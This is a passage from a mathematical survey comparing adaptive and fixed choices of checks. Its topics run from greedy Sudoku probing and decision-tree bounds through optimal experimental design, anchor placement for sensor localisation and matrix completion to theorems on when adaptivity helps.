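A natural rule for the prober is to choose the cell whose answer should eliminate the most grids. For each unrevealed cell, the prober sorts the remaining grids by the digit they have there. If S1, S2 and so on are the sizes of these groups and V is their total, and all remaining grids are equally likely, the expected number of grids left after the check is

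(S1² + S2² + …) / V

The prober reveals the cell with the lowest result. This rule is *greedy*, meaning that the prober chooses the best next step without planning beyond it.

Suppose the hidden grid is the four-by-four grid with groups A to D. At the start, every cell contains each digit in 72 of the 288 possible grids, so all cells are equally good first choices. The prober reveals row 1, column 1, and finds a 1.

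If the next check is a cell in the same row, column or box as the revealed 1, it can't contain another 1. Each of the other three digits appears there in 24 grids, so 24 grids remain whatever the answer. Checking row 2, column 3 also leaves 24 grids on average. The top-right box must have its 1 in row 2, so half the grids, 36, have a 1 in this cell, and each of the other three digits appears there in 12. In any cell of the diagonally opposite box, each of the four digits appears in 18 grids, so only 18 remain after checking one. The prober therefore chooses a cell in that box, row 4, column 4.

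| Check | Cell | Answer | Grids left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 1, column 1 | 1 | 72 |
| 2 | Row 4, column 4 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | Row 1, column 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Row 3, column 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Row 2, column 1 | 3 | 1 |

The two 1s also fix the positions of the other two 1s, so checking either of those would reveal nothing new. Each of the other cells has three possible digits, and each digit appears there in six grids. After the third check, row 3, column 3 is a good choice because it splits the six remaining grids into three pairs, while row 1, column 3 would split them into two groups of three. The last two grids differ only in the four cells of group C, so the prober has to check one of those.

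If the second check had returned a 2, the best third cell would instead have been row 2, column 3, which shares no row, column or box with either revealed cell. Checking it would split the 18 remaining grids into groups of 6, 6, 3 and 3. Identifying the grid would then take one more check if three grids remained and two if six remained.

Working through every possible answer shows that the greedy rule needs at most five checks and 4.75 on average. No plan can have a lower worst case, because the counting argument gives a lower bound of five.

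### How close does the greedy rule come to the best plan?

Identifying one of N candidates takes at least log2 N yes-or-no questions. Hyafil and Rivest proved that finding the best decision tree is NP-complete in general, so Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, asks when the greedy rule for choosing questions comes within a constant factor of log2 N.

His answer involves two numbers. The *coherence parameter* c measures balance, and it is 0 if some mixture of questions gets equal shares of yes and no from every candidate. (This is unrelated to the coherence of a matrix.) The other number, k, measures how gradually the answers change. It must be possible to get from any question to any other through a chain of questions in which each step changes the answer for at most k candidates. The greedy rule then needs at most

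log N / log(1/λ), where λ is the larger of (1 + c)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2)

questions, rounded up. In the search for a hidden number between 0 and 1, neighbouring points differ for only one candidate. With k = 1 and c = 0, λ is 2/3 and the limit is about 1.7 × log2 N.

The condition fits Sudoku poorly. Any two questions of the form "does this cell contain this digit?" have different answers in at least 72 of the 288 four-by-four grids. Nowak's limit is therefore above 400 questions, but only 64 such questions exist.

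Other guarantees apply to any list of candidates and any set of checks. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, divide the expected number of eliminated candidates by the cost of the check and choose the check with the highest result. With m candidates, the average total cost is at most

8 × (1 + ln m)

times that of the best plan. The candidates can have unequal probabilities and the checks unequal costs.

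*Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) gives an algorithm for cases where no single check eliminates many candidates. The algorithm finds a low-cost group of checks that together split the candidates into small enough parts. It works through the group until few enough candidates remain, then finds a new group for those. Its worst-case cost is less than 3.65 × log2 m times the lowest possible, and its average cost is less than 7.3 × log2 m times the lowest possible.

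The logarithm can't be removed in general. Zhuo and Nagarajan cite proofs that it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor better than ln m when candidates have unequal probabilities, or better than 4 when the probabilities are equal. These results concern arbitrary lists of candidates, so they don't show that planning checks for Sudoku is hard.

For a nine-by-nine grid, the guarantees are too loose to be useful. Zhuo and Nagarajan's formula gives a bound of about 410 times the best plan's average number of checks. But any 78 cells determine the grid, and every plan needs at least 22.9 checks on average, so even revealing the cells in reading order takes at most 3.4 times as many checks on average as the best plan. The guarantees are more useful when there are many more possible checks than a good plan needs, as in medical diagnosis with hundreds of available tests.

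The greedy rule is also hard to carry out, because the prober must know what share of the remaining grids has each digit in each cell, and nobody can list 6.67 × 10^21 grids. Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (2009), in *On the cavity method for decimated random constraint satisfaction problems*, note that calculating such shares exactly is #P-complete for puzzles in general. This means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to verify. They use *belief propagation*, a fast method that repeatedly updates probabilities passed between cells and rules and often gives good approximations.

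Eppstein and Zhang give an exact algorithm for counting the grids that match a set of clues. The computation it needs roughly doubles with each hidden cell, so it is least practical at the start, when most cells are still hidden.

Wrong answers increase the number of questions needed. Crossing out every grid that disagrees with an answer permanently removes the true grid if that answer is wrong. Nowak's simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the plan has five yes-or-no questions, his formula gives 29 repeats of each question for a 95 per cent chance of success, but a direct calculation shows that five are enough. Both figures assume independent errors. Nowak also proposes lowering the weight of grids that disagree with an answer instead of crossing them out, which avoids most of the repetition.

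### Grids that need nearly every cell as a clue

The grid with groups A to D is the smallest case of a construction by Eppstein and Zhang, who wanted grids that force the setter to give many clues. Each group is a *Latin square*, a grid in which every row and column contains each of its symbols once, with no rule about boxes. Nine three-by-three Latin squares can form a nine-by-nine Sudoku grid in the same way. One of them might use the digits 1, 2 and 3 to fill the first three cells of rows 1, 4 and 7.

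If a setter puts only one clue in such a square, the other two digits can trade places. Each square therefore needs at least two clues, and the grid needs at least 18. Eppstein and Zhang count about 2.5 × 10^15 grids of this type. For 16-by-16 Sudoku, they build a grid from sixteen copies of a four-by-four Latin square that needs five clues, so the grid needs at least 80. For the 16-by-16 grid that needs the fewest clues, the conjectured minimum is 56.

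*A counting proof for the smallest critical set in a Latin square* (Bean, 2026) proves that every Latin square with n rows needs at least n²/4 clues, rounded down, and that some square of each size needs exactly that many. A Sudoku grid packed with n² of these squares therefore needs clues in at least about a quarter of its cells. The result settles a conjecture that the statistician John Nelder made in 1979. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude produced much of the argument under Bean's direction.

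Bean's proof shows that with fewer clues, the number of solutions is always even, so it can't be one. For instance, a three-by-three Latin square with a single clue has four solutions. The proof writes the number of solutions as a coefficient in a product with one factor for each row, and tracks only whether that coefficient is odd or even.

Let k be n/2, rounded down. For a row with t empty cells, Bean rewrites the factor so that every term uses at least t − k entries from a smaller table with (n − k)² entries. A term that uses the same entry twice cancels out. With m clues, the rows together use at least

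n² − m − n × k

entries. If this is more than (n − k)², every term must repeat an entry, so everything cancels and the number of solutions is even. In a five-by-five square with five clues, the rows use at least 25 − 5 − 10 = 10 entries from a table of nine.

Revealing a quarter of the cells is enough only for the easiest Latin squares. Ghandehari, Hatami and Mahmoodian proved in *On the size of the minimum critical set of a Latin square* that some n × n squares need at least about n² − e × n^(5/3) clues, where e is 2.718. The share of cells that must be revealed in these squares approaches 100% as n grows.

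In July 2026, Eppstein and Zhang proved that large Sudoku grids are typically like this. For a grid with N rows, all but a fraction 1/2^(N²) of the valid grids need at least

N² − O(N² / log N)

clues, where O(…) means at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The share of cells that the setter can leave blank therefore shrinks towards zero as the grid grows, although only as fast as 1 / log N.

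The proof compares the number of grids with the number of puzzles. Keevash showed that there are about (N/e³)^(N²) valid grids, and e³ is about 20. This is the same as if each cell could be filled independently with any of N/20 digits. A setter with m clues can choose their positions in at most 2^(N²) ways and their digits in at most N^m ways. Each puzzle identifies at most one grid, so m must be large enough for

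2^(N²) × N^m

to cover the grids. The choice of positions is worth at most a factor of 2 per cell, while each clue's digit is worth a factor of N. The setter's knowledge of where to put the clues is therefore a large advantage in a small grid and a negligible one in a very large grid.

The theorem's minimum rises slowly with grid size. If smaller terms are ignored, the calculation gives no useful minimum for grids with fewer than 81 rows. It shows that nearly all grids with 10,000 rows need clues in at least 52 per cent of their cells, and nearly all grids with a million rows in at least 68 per cent. For nine-by-nine grids, the exact counts show only that some need at least 11 clues, whereas all of them are known to need at least 17.

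A prober can't do better than the setter on any grid, so every adaptive plan also fails on nearly all large grids. A later section covers general theorems on when adaptive choice doesn't help.

Sudoku's rules leave so much to check because they divide the number of choices per cell by only about 20, however many digits there are. In a grid with a million rows, a typical cell still has the equivalent of 50,000 free choices. In a square table of fixed rank, by contrast, the number of degrees of freedom per cell falls towards zero as the table grows, so a smaller and smaller share of the entries can be enough to identify the whole table.

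## Where should checks go when all must be chosen in advance?

A checker can't always wait for one answer before choosing the next check. A postal survey goes out in one batch, and an engineer who bolts radio beacons to a building can't easily move them afterwards. Waiting also doesn't always help, as the example of the twelve film customers showed. In *optimal design*, the branch of statistics that deals with plans made entirely in advance, the checker uses what they already know about the structure to work out how much error each plan would leave.

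### Four ways to score a plan

Suppose a checker wants to know the weights of two objects and can make two weighings, each with an error of variance 1. Weighing each object alone gives estimates with variance 1. On a balance with two pans, the checker can instead weigh both objects together and then weigh the first against the second. Half the sum of the two results estimates the first weight, and half their difference estimates the second, each with variance 0.5.

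In general, there are p unknown numbers, and each check returns a known combination of them plus an error. Write the p coefficients of that combination as a column x. On the balance, x is (1, 1) for the first weighing and (1, −1) for the second. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², the plan's *information matrix* is

M = (x1 x1ᵀ + x2 x2ᵀ + …) / σ²

where x xᵀ is the table of all products of two coefficients. Each check adds one such table to the total. The diagonal of the inverse matrix, M⁻¹, gives the variances of the best estimates. For the balance, M has 2s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so M⁻¹ has 0.5s. The answers appear nowhere in the formula, which is why the checker can compare plans before making any checks.

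Any plan leaves some error in the estimate of each unknown number, so the checker also has to choose how to combine these errors into one measure. Statisticians label the common choices with letters.

| Criterion | What the best plan makes as small as possible | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | The sum of the variances | Sum of the diagonal of M⁻¹ |
| D | The volume of the region that probably contains the true values | Determinant of M⁻¹ |
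| E | The variance in the worst direction | Largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ |
| G | The variance of the worst-predicted entry | Largest value of xᵀ M⁻¹ x over all entries |

The criteria can rank plans differently. Suppose one plan leaves two independent errors with variances 0.2 and 4, and another leaves two with variance 1 each. The first plan is better by the D criterion, because 0.2 × 4 is less than 1 × 1. The second is better by the A criterion (2 against 4.2) and by the E criterion (1 against 4).

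Under the G criterion, the checker chooses checks that make the variance of the worst-predicted entry as small as possible. Suppose seven entries, at positions −3 to 3, have true values on a straight line. The unknowns are the line's height at position 0 and its slope, so x is (1, position) for each entry. If the checker spreads n checks evenly and each has an error of variance 1, the two end entries are predicted worst, with a variance of 3.25/n. Putting half the checks at each end lowers this to 2/n.

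Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the D and G criteria lead to the same plan if the checker can give each entry any share of the budget, including a fraction of a check. Under that plan, the largest prediction variance of any entry is p × σ² / n.

The proof is short. Let M now be the information per check for errors of variance 1. If the checker weights each entry by its share of the budget, the average of xᵀ M⁻¹ x is p for every plan, so the largest value can't be below p. Moving a small share of the budget to an entry changes the logarithm of the determinant of M at the rate

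xᵀ M⁻¹ x − p

When the determinant is as large as possible, no move can increase it, so no entry has a value above p. The argument also shows how to improve any plan, by moving some of the budget to the entry with the highest variance. In the straight-line example, where p is 2, the even plan gives the end entries a value of 3.25, so the ends should get more checks.

Under the even plan, xᵀ M⁻¹ x equals the rank times the entry's leverage score, so its largest value is the rank times the coherence. The best plan lowers that largest value to the rank. For a structure with a coherence of 50, the even plan therefore needs 50 times as many checks as the best plan to reach the same worst-case variance.

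A real plan needs whole checks, and rounding is hard when the budget is small. Kozyrev and Osinsky (2026), in *Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling*, study how to choose k of n possible checks so that the results determine all the entries as stably as possible. When k equals p, it is NP-hard even to come within a fixed factor of the best choice. Their algorithm guarantees that the variances of all n predicted entries, for errors of variance 1, add up to at most

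p × (n − p + 1) / (k − p + 1)

With 1000 entries and 10 unknown numbers, this allows an average variance of 9.9 for 10 checks, 0.9 for 20 and 0.24 for 50. The ideal plan with fractional checks would give at most 0.5 for 20 checks and 0.2 for 50. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to n, while that of earlier methods with the same guarantee grew at least as fast as n².

### Anchors along a chain

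In many problems, unlike those discussed so far, the checks are exact and the structure is noisy. Suppose a surveyor wants the heights of seven posts along a road and has estimated the change in height from each post to the next. The six estimates have independent errors with variance 1. The surveyor can also pay for the exact height of a few posts, which then serve as anchors.

With one anchor, the surveyor finds a post's height by adding up the steps from the anchor, so the variance of that height is the number of steps. The variances add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 if the anchor is post 1, and to 12 if it is the middle post.

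A post between two anchors has an estimate from each side. If it is a steps from one anchor and b steps from the other, the best weighted average of the two estimates has a variance of

a × b / (a + b)

With anchors at both ends, the five posts between them have variances of 5/6, 8/6, 9/6, 8/6 and 5/6.

| Anchors | Total variance |
|---|---|
| Post 1 | 21 |
| Post 4 | 12 |
| Posts 1 and 7 | 5.83 |
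| Posts 2 and 6 | 4.5 |
| Posts 2, 4 and 6 | 3 |
| Posts 1, 4 and 7 | 2.67 |

Posts 2 and 6 are the best pair. Moving the anchors inwards from the ends gives each end post a variance of 1, but it shortens the stretch between the anchors from six steps to four, and the total variance in that stretch falls from 5.83 to 2.5. Anchors should therefore be spread out, usually slightly inside the edges. In a long chain, the total is lowest when the stretch beyond the last anchor is about a third as long as the gap between neighbouring anchors, which puts two anchors about a fifth of the chain's length from each end. The rule is only approximate in a short chain, because anchors must stand at posts, and the best three anchors here include both ends.

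For two positions, the straight-line example had the opposite answer, which was to put all the checks at the ends. The rule connecting the entries held equally well at any distance from the checks, and checking the ends gave the best measure of the slope. In the chain, however, each link adds its own error.

### Choosing labels on a graph

The same calculation works for any network of linked items. Ma, Garnett and Schneider (2012), in *Submodularity in Batch Active Learning and Survey Problems on Gaussian Random Fields*, consider a graph whose nodes are items with unknown values, or *labels*, and whose lines have weights that show how similar two items are. In their model, a set of values is less probable the more that strongly linked items differ. More exactly, the logarithm of its probability falls in proportion to the sum, over all lines, of

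weight × (difference between the two values)²

The *graph Laplacian* is a matrix with each item's total line weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of the line between each pair of items in the other cells. To find the remaining uncertainty, the checker deletes the rows and columns of the checked items and inverts what is left. Up to a constant factor, the diagonal of the result gives the variances of the unchecked items, and the other cells give their covariances. For the seven posts, this gives the same totals as in the table.

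This calculation depends on which items the checker chooses but not on the answers, so waiting for answers can't improve the plan. This holds for any Gaussian model (one in which all values follow bell curves) if the checker knows the correlations and the size of the errors at the start.

Ma and colleagues use two criteria. To predict every item, they minimise the sum of the variances, which they call *V-optimality*. For a survey that needs only the overall total or proportion, they minimise the sum of all the cells in the covariance table, because errors in the same direction add up. The two criteria can lead to different choices. Anchors at posts 1, 4 and 7 give the lowest total variance, 2.67 against 3 for posts 2, 4 and 6. But posts 2, 4 and 6 are better for estimating the sum of all seven heights, with a variance of 3 against 4. This is because anchors at 1, 4 and 7 leave pairs of neighbouring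 posts, such as 2 and 3, whose errors tend to be in the same direction.

Finding the best set of items is NP-hard in general, so Ma and colleagues use a greedy rule that repeatedly adds the item that removes the most variance per unit of cost. They prove that the greedy plan removes at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the variance that the best plan of the same cost would remove.

The proof relies on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call *submodularity*. In Ma and colleagues' model, making other checks never increases the value of an extra one. For example, if the surveyor already knows the height of post 1, adding post 6 removes 16 of the total variance of 21. If the surveyor also knows post 4, adding post 6 removes only 4.5.

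In other structures, one check can make another more useful. If a total is the sum of two unrelated parts, checking one part reveals the other only if the checker knows the total. A greedy checker could overlook the pair of checks, on the total and on one part, because neither looks useful enough by itself. Ma and colleagues' model rules this out because its links only pull values together.

The guarantee covers only the variance removed, so a plan can meet it and still leave much more variance than the best plan. Starting from post 1, the best two additions are posts 4 and 7, which remove 18.33 and leave 2.67. A plan that removed only 63 per cent as much would leave 9.4. The greedy rule does far better than that here. It chooses post 6 and then post 3 or 4, which leaves 2.83.

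The theorem also needs a starting point, either one known label or a rough prior estimate for every item, because without one the variance is infinite. A surveyor who knows no heights and applies the greedy rule picks post 4 first. The surveyor can't undo that choice, and the best partner for post 4 is an end post, which leaves a total variance of 7.33, compared with 4.5 for posts 2 and 6.

Ma and colleagues tested V-optimality on a network of 1,711 computer scientists, linked by the number of papers they had written together. The task was to identify each person's research area, out of four, from a small number of labels. Averaged over 120 runs, V-optimality did better than both random selection and a common rule that picks the items sharing the most information with the rest.

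### When an anchor is wrong

All these plans treat anchors as true. In the Gaussian model without prior estimates, every other estimate is a weighted average of the anchors, plus any known steps between them, so an error in an anchor spreads to its neighbours. Suppose the surveyor uses posts 2 and 6 as anchors and records post 2 as 4 units too high. Post 1 has no other anchor on its side, so its estimate is also 4 too high. The estimates for posts 3, 4 and 5 are too high by 3, 2 and 1, and posts 6 and 7 are unaffected. The mistake adds 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30 to the total squared error of the five estimated posts, but the calculated variance stays at 4.5 because it doesn't depend on the recorded values. With only one anchor, every estimate would be 4 units too high.

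A second anchor gives some chance of noticing that one is wrong. The estimated steps from post 2 to post 6 should add up to the difference between the two recorded heights, give or take a standard deviation of 2. A mismatch of 4 is suspicious, but it could come from post 2, post 6 or one of the steps. With anchors at posts 1, 4 and 7, an error of 4 at post 4 would cause mismatches on both sides, in opposite directions, which points to post 4. An error at an end post would cause only one mismatch. Minimising variance leaves out this benefit because it assumes that no anchor is wrong.

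### Labels that are categories

The Gaussian variance doesn't depend on the answers because the model treats labels as numbers on a continuous scale. Miller and Murray (2023), in *Dirichlet Active Learning*, point out that this suits predicting quantities better than classifying items. Suppose each post belongs to class 0 or class 1 and the checker has looked at posts 2 and 6. If their classes differ, the class must change somewhere between them, so post 4 is a good one to check. If their classes match, the posts between them probably share that class. But the Gaussian variance of post 4 is the same in both cases.

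Miller and Murray instead let each checked label count as a partial vote for its class at similar items. If an item has n1 and n2 votes for two classes, including a small starting number for each, and N votes in total, its uncertainty is

(N² − n1² − n2²) / (N² × (N + 1))

An item might start with one vote for each class and receive one more vote in total from nearby labels. If those labels agree, the counts are 2 and 1 and the uncertainty is 0.111. If they are evenly split, the counts are 1.5 each and the uncertainty is 0.125. Because the uncertainty depends on the answers, the checker has a reason to wait for them, although the difference is small in this example.

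The vote-based score also takes less computation. The work to compute it for one item grows only with the number of classes, while scoring an item by how much it would reduce the total variance takes work that grows with the size of the whole dataset.

### Placing anchors around an unknown position

Measuring a sensor's distance to an anchor helps locate the sensor along the line between them but gives almost no information about its position sideways. If the distance error has variance σ², the reading adds u uᵀ / σ² to the information matrix, where u is an arrow of length 1 from the anchor to the sensor. The inverse of this matrix gives the *Cramér-Rao bound*, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of the position, so engineers can compare anchor layouts without choosing an estimation method. But the arrows depend on where the sensor is, so a fixed plan has to work for every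 place it might be.

For two anchors, the bound depends on the angle between them as seen from the sensor. Ling, Alexander and Lau (2012), in *On Quantification of Anchor Placement*, give the factor by which the layout multiplies the distance error:

√2 / |sin(angle)|

The factor is lowest at 90 degrees, where it is 1.4. It rises to 2.8 at 30 degrees and 8.1 at 10 degrees, and is infinite when the sensor and both anchors are in line. For more than two anchors, Ling and colleagues use the factor for the best pair. This ignores the other anchors but makes it easy to score a layout by averaging over an area.

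They simulated a device moving through 8,190 points filling a 100-by-100 square, where the distance errors had a standard deviation of 0.3. With anchors at three corners, a fast least squares method had an average error of 0.42. With anchors almost in line near the left edge, at (0, 100), (7, 50) and (3, 40), its average error was 4.01. A slower method that repeatedly improved its estimate had average errors of 0.37 and 0.76, respectively. The average factors for the two layouts were 1.5 and 2.6, so the calculation predicted which layout was better but not how large the fast method's error would be.

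The Cramér-Rao bound also ignores the mirror-image position that remains possible when all the anchors are in line, because it measures only how well a sensor's position can be distinguished from others nearby. Chepuri, Leus and van der Veen (2013), in *Sparsity-Exploiting Anchor Placement for Localization in Sensor Networks*, note that the bound is infinite if the sensor is also on the line and finite otherwise. An engineer who relies on the bound alone might therefore approve a layout that leaves it unclear which side of the line the sensor is on. Knowing the side in advance removes the ambiguity.

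The same thing happens in three dimensions when all the anchors lie in one plane. In *Outlier Detection and Optimal Anchor Placement for 3D Underwater Optical Wireless Sensor Networks Localization*, Saeed, Al-Naffouri and Alouini (2018) consider seabed sensors that find their positions from surface buoys. They argue that buoys at the same depth cannot determine the sensors' positions, however many there are, so the design must also specify the anchors' depths.

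Chepuri and colleagues choose the fewest anchors that keep the location error everywhere in an area within a set limit, such as 4 centimetres with 95 per cent probability. Trying every way to place 14 anchors on a grid of 80 spots, for 608 possible sensor positions, would take about 10^17 tests. So they give each spot a continuous weight, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then repeat the calculation with penalties that push small weights to zero. Because signals fade with distance, their method chose spots close to the sensors.

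Large networks often have too few anchors for every sensor to reach three. Ling and colleagues describe the usual remedy, in which each sensor becomes an anchor for others once its position is known. Errors then build up, as they do along the chain of posts. Saeed and colleagues warn that one badly wrong distance can spread errors through the whole network. Their method looks for such distances and removes them while filling in the missing ones.

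### When walls block the signals

The usual advice to surround the target assumes signals travel in straight lines. In *Optimal Anchor Placement for Wireless Localization in Mixed LOS and NLOS Scenarios*, Duggal, Buehrer and colleagues (2026) study drones used as anchors to locate people inside a ten-storey building, for instance during a fire. The walls and floors block most signals, so a signal from a drone above or below a person's floor reaches them by bending around the edge of a window.

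They reduce each layout to two numbers. S is the sum of the anchors' information weights, which are higher for stronger signals. To get r, draw an arrow for each anchor with its weight as the length and double the angle of its information as the direction, then join the arrows end to end. The distance from start to finish is r. For a position on a known floor, the criteria are

A = 4S / (S² − r²), D = 4 / (S² − r²), E = 2 / (S − r)

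If the weights don't depend on where the anchors are, S is fixed and all three criteria are best when r is 0, meaning that the arrows form a closed loop. Two anchors of equal weight at right angles achieve this, because doubling the angle makes their arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. A closed loop is possible only if no anchor's weight is larger than the sum of the others. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, r can't be less than 1.

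When signals fade with distance, the criteria can disagree, because a spot with a strong signal may have a poor angle. Duggal and colleagues prove that the A value is always between one and two times the E value, so a plan with a good E value also has a reasonably good A value.

Bending changes which angles are useful. In the model, a drone 9 metres from the wall and 12 metres above a person's floor provides information from the same direction as a drone 15 metres from the wall at floor height, because √(9² + 12²) = 15, but the higher drone's signal is weaker. A drone's useful angle therefore depends on which floor the person is on, so no single layout can be ideal for everyone.

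Duggal and colleagues chose layouts to help the worst-placed of 40 people, four on each floor. The best four anchors formed a tilted rhombus instead of the evenly spaced ring that is usually recommended. The researchers allowed anchors only in front of one wall, so this doesn't show that using one side is better than using all four. Adding a fifth anchor helped less than adding the fourth. These results are calculated bounds, and they assume that the receiver can reliably pick out the bent signal from the echoes. For the finest grids of possible spots, the solver could not always prove within its 70-second limit that it had found the best layout.

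### Using a related table to choose rows and columns

In a matrix, the checker usually doesn't know the patterns that determine which entries are informative. *Optimal Transfer Learning for Missing Not-at-Random Matrix Completion* gets these patterns from a related matrix. The problem comes from biology, where an experiment often measures whole rows and columns at once. The checker picks some rows and columns of the target matrix and gets noisy values for the entries where they cross. The paper calls this active sampling, but it is a fixed design because the checker makes every choice before seeing any value in the target matrix.

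No method can fill in the target table accurately from these entries alone, because most rows and columns have no checks. The related table helps if the target's row and column patterns are combinations of the related table's. For a target of rank r, the only unknowns are then the r² weights that connect the row patterns to the column patterns, and the checker can estimate them by least squares.

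The checker finds a G-optimal plan for the rows and another for the columns, then draws rows and columns at random according to their shares in those plans. The paper uses Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem to prove that combining the two plans gives a G-optimal plan for the entries. If the only nonzero entry in the related table is in row 3 and column 5, the plan always picks that row and column, which a uniformly random selection would probably miss.

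Suppose the target has d rows and n columns, the checker picks a rows and b columns, counting repeats, and each answer has an error of variance σ². With high probability, the squared error of the worst entry is at most a constant times

r² × σ² × log(d + n) / (a × b) + r² × ε² × s²

where ε measures the error in the patterns estimated from the related table and s is the strength of the target's strongest pattern. The first part shrinks as the checker picks more rows and columns. The second part does not, so a poor related table sets a limit on the accuracy. No method can do better in the worst case than a constant times r² × σ² / (a × b), which matches the first part except for the logarithm.

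The paper's bound for randomly chosen rows and columns is larger than its bound for the G-optimal plan by a factor of the row coherence times the column coherence. Even with the G-optimal plan, learning the patterns from a noisy related table may still require incoherence. The paper gives a guarantee for that stage without incoherence only for symmetric tables of rank one.

The paper tests the method on two pairs of biological tables. The first pair shows the activity of 300 genes in 31 patients with sepsis, with day 1 as the related table and day 2 as the target. Choosing rows and columns by the G-optimal plan was no better than choosing them at random, and the plan's results varied more between runs. The tables have fairly low coherence, so there was little to gain from the plan.

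The second pair shows how often 251 substances take part in the same chemical reactions in two species of bacteria, *E. coli* and *P. putida*. These tables have almost the highest possible coherence. The G-optimal plan kept the worst error low, while random selection did very badly on that measure. Random selection did relatively well on the average error because most entries don't depend on the few important rows and columns.

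In both tests, the related table was complete and the answers had errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The theorem requires at least 20 × r × log(d + n) row picks, which is about 460 for the gene table with its 31 patients, so for tables of this size the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

Simulations showed the same dependence on coherence. On 200-by-200 tables with all their information in a few rows and columns, the G-optimal plan's average squared error was about a ninth that of random selection when each used a tenth of the rows and columns. On less extreme tables, the two did about equally well.

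## When does choosing adaptively gain nothing?

A checker who must choose every check in advance sometimes does almost as well as one who chooses adaptively. Suppose a surveyor wants to know the height of a circular road at every point, and knows only that its slope never exceeds 10 per cent. The road is 1,000 metres long and the surveyor can take only ten exact readings. If the readings are 100 metres apart, every point is within 50 metres of one, so the surveyor can estimate the height at every point to within 5 metres.

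Seeing each reading before choosing the next place can't improve this guarantee. The surveyor may get the same height every time, which gives no reason to prefer one stretch to another. Ten readings always leave a gap of at least 100 metres, and the middle of that gap could be 5 metres higher or lower than the readings.

On some roads, earlier readings do help the surveyor choose later ones. If two readings 100 metres apart differ by 10 metres, the most the slope limit allows, the road must climb at a constant slope between them. The surveyor then knows every height in that stretch and can use the remaining readings elsewhere. But the guarantee has to hold for every road, including the hardest, where earlier readings give no such help.

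### The classical theorem and its proof

Joseph Traub and Henryk Woźniakowski set out a general version of this result in 1980. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, give it with four assumptions:

- The measurements are linear, so measuring the sum of two objects gives the sum of their measurements. Reading one entry of a table is linear.
- The quantity that the checker wants is linear too, such as the whole object or its total.
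- The set of possible objects is *symmetric*, which means that if x is possible, so is −x.
- The set is *convex*, which means that if two objects are possible, so is any weighted average of them.

If the answers are exact and the checker makes no random choices, the best fixed design has at most twice the worst-case error of the best adaptive method with the same number of measurements.

1. Run the adaptive method on the object that is zero everywhere, so that every answer is zero. The measurements it makes become the fixed design.
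2. Call a possible object h a *fooling object* if all these measurements give zero on it. The adaptive method then makes the same measurements on h as on the zero object and gives the same estimate. The same goes for −h. Since h and −h differ by twice the size of h, the estimate is wrong by at least the size of h for one of them. If R is the size of the largest fooling object, the adaptive method's worst-case error is at least R.
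3. Now use the fixed design on an unknown object x, and take as the estimate any possible object g that matches the answers. By symmetry, −g is possible. By convexity, so is the average of x and −g, which is (x − g)/2.
4. The measurements agree on x and g, so by linearity they all give zero on (x − g)/2. This makes it a fooling object, with a size of at most R. The estimate is therefore off by at most 2R.

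In the road example, choosing adaptively gains nothing, not even the factor of two. Unlike in the Gaussian model of the previous section, the answers do affect the remaining uncertainty, but in the worst case they are all identical and reveal as little as possible. Krieg and Ullrich conclude that if adaptive methods clearly do better in practice, a convex symmetric set is a poor model of the problem.

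### Dropping one assumption at a time

Choosing adaptively can help when the question is not linear. Suppose a continuous function rises steadily from −1 at position 0 to 1 at position 1, and the checker wants to know where it crosses zero. With n fixed checks, the smallest error the checker can guarantee is 1/(2(n + 1)). *Bisection*, the halving search from the section on puzzles, reduces this to 1/2^(n+1). With ten checks, the errors are about 0.045 and 0.0005.

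A set can also be convex without being symmetric. Krieg and Ullrich describe Erich Novak's example of such a set, the infinite lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to at most 1. The numbers in each list form a tree in which each one has two others below it, neither larger than itself. A checker who finds a small number can ignore everything beneath it. After n checks, a simple adaptive method has an error of at most 1/(n + 3) on any entry, while every fixed design has an error of at least a constant times 1/(√n × log n).

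Adaptivity can help far more when the measurements are not linear. Krieg and Ullrich give a method that recovers 1,000 unknown numbers, to any chosen accuracy, from 11 adaptive measurements that are continuous but not linear. A fixed design needs 1,000 measurements. They don't consider the method practical, and even very small measurement errors take away much of its advantage.

Random choices weaken the theorem because the proof needs a single object that fools the method every time. If the checker picks measurements at random, an object that fools one draw may be detected by another. *On the Power of Adaption and Randomization* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024) reports that Stefan Heinrich recently settled a long-open question by showing that adaptivity can help randomised methods even on convex symmetric sets. One of the most extreme examples since then involves very long lists of numbers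 whose absolute values add up to at most 1. With n measurements, a randomised adaptive method can reduce the largest error on any entry by a factor of about n, ignoring logarithms, which randomised methods that choose everything in advance don't achieve.

The 2024 paper left open how large the gain can be on convex sets that are not symmetric, and its upper limit grew as n^1.5 for n measurements. *On the Power of Adaption and Randomization 2* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, October 2026) lowered this limit to 27n for every convex set on which the quantity to be estimated is bounded. If the error is measured as straight-line distance, the limit is 13.5 × √n. For 100 measurements, these limits are 2,700 and 135.

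| Possible objects | Adaptive method | Gain in known examples | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex and symmetric | No random choices | Slight | 2 |
| Convex and symmetric | Random choices | About n / log n | 27n |
| Convex, not symmetric | No random choices | About √n / log n | 27n |
| Convex, not symmetric | Random choices | About n / log n | 27n |

Each gain is the factor by which the error falls, and "about" means that constants are left out. The limits of 27n compare an adaptive method that makes n measurements with a fixed design that makes 2n − 1. The fixed design in this comparison can also use any weighted sum of entries, which a checker who reads one entry at a time can't do.

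### Looking for a few nonzero entries in noise

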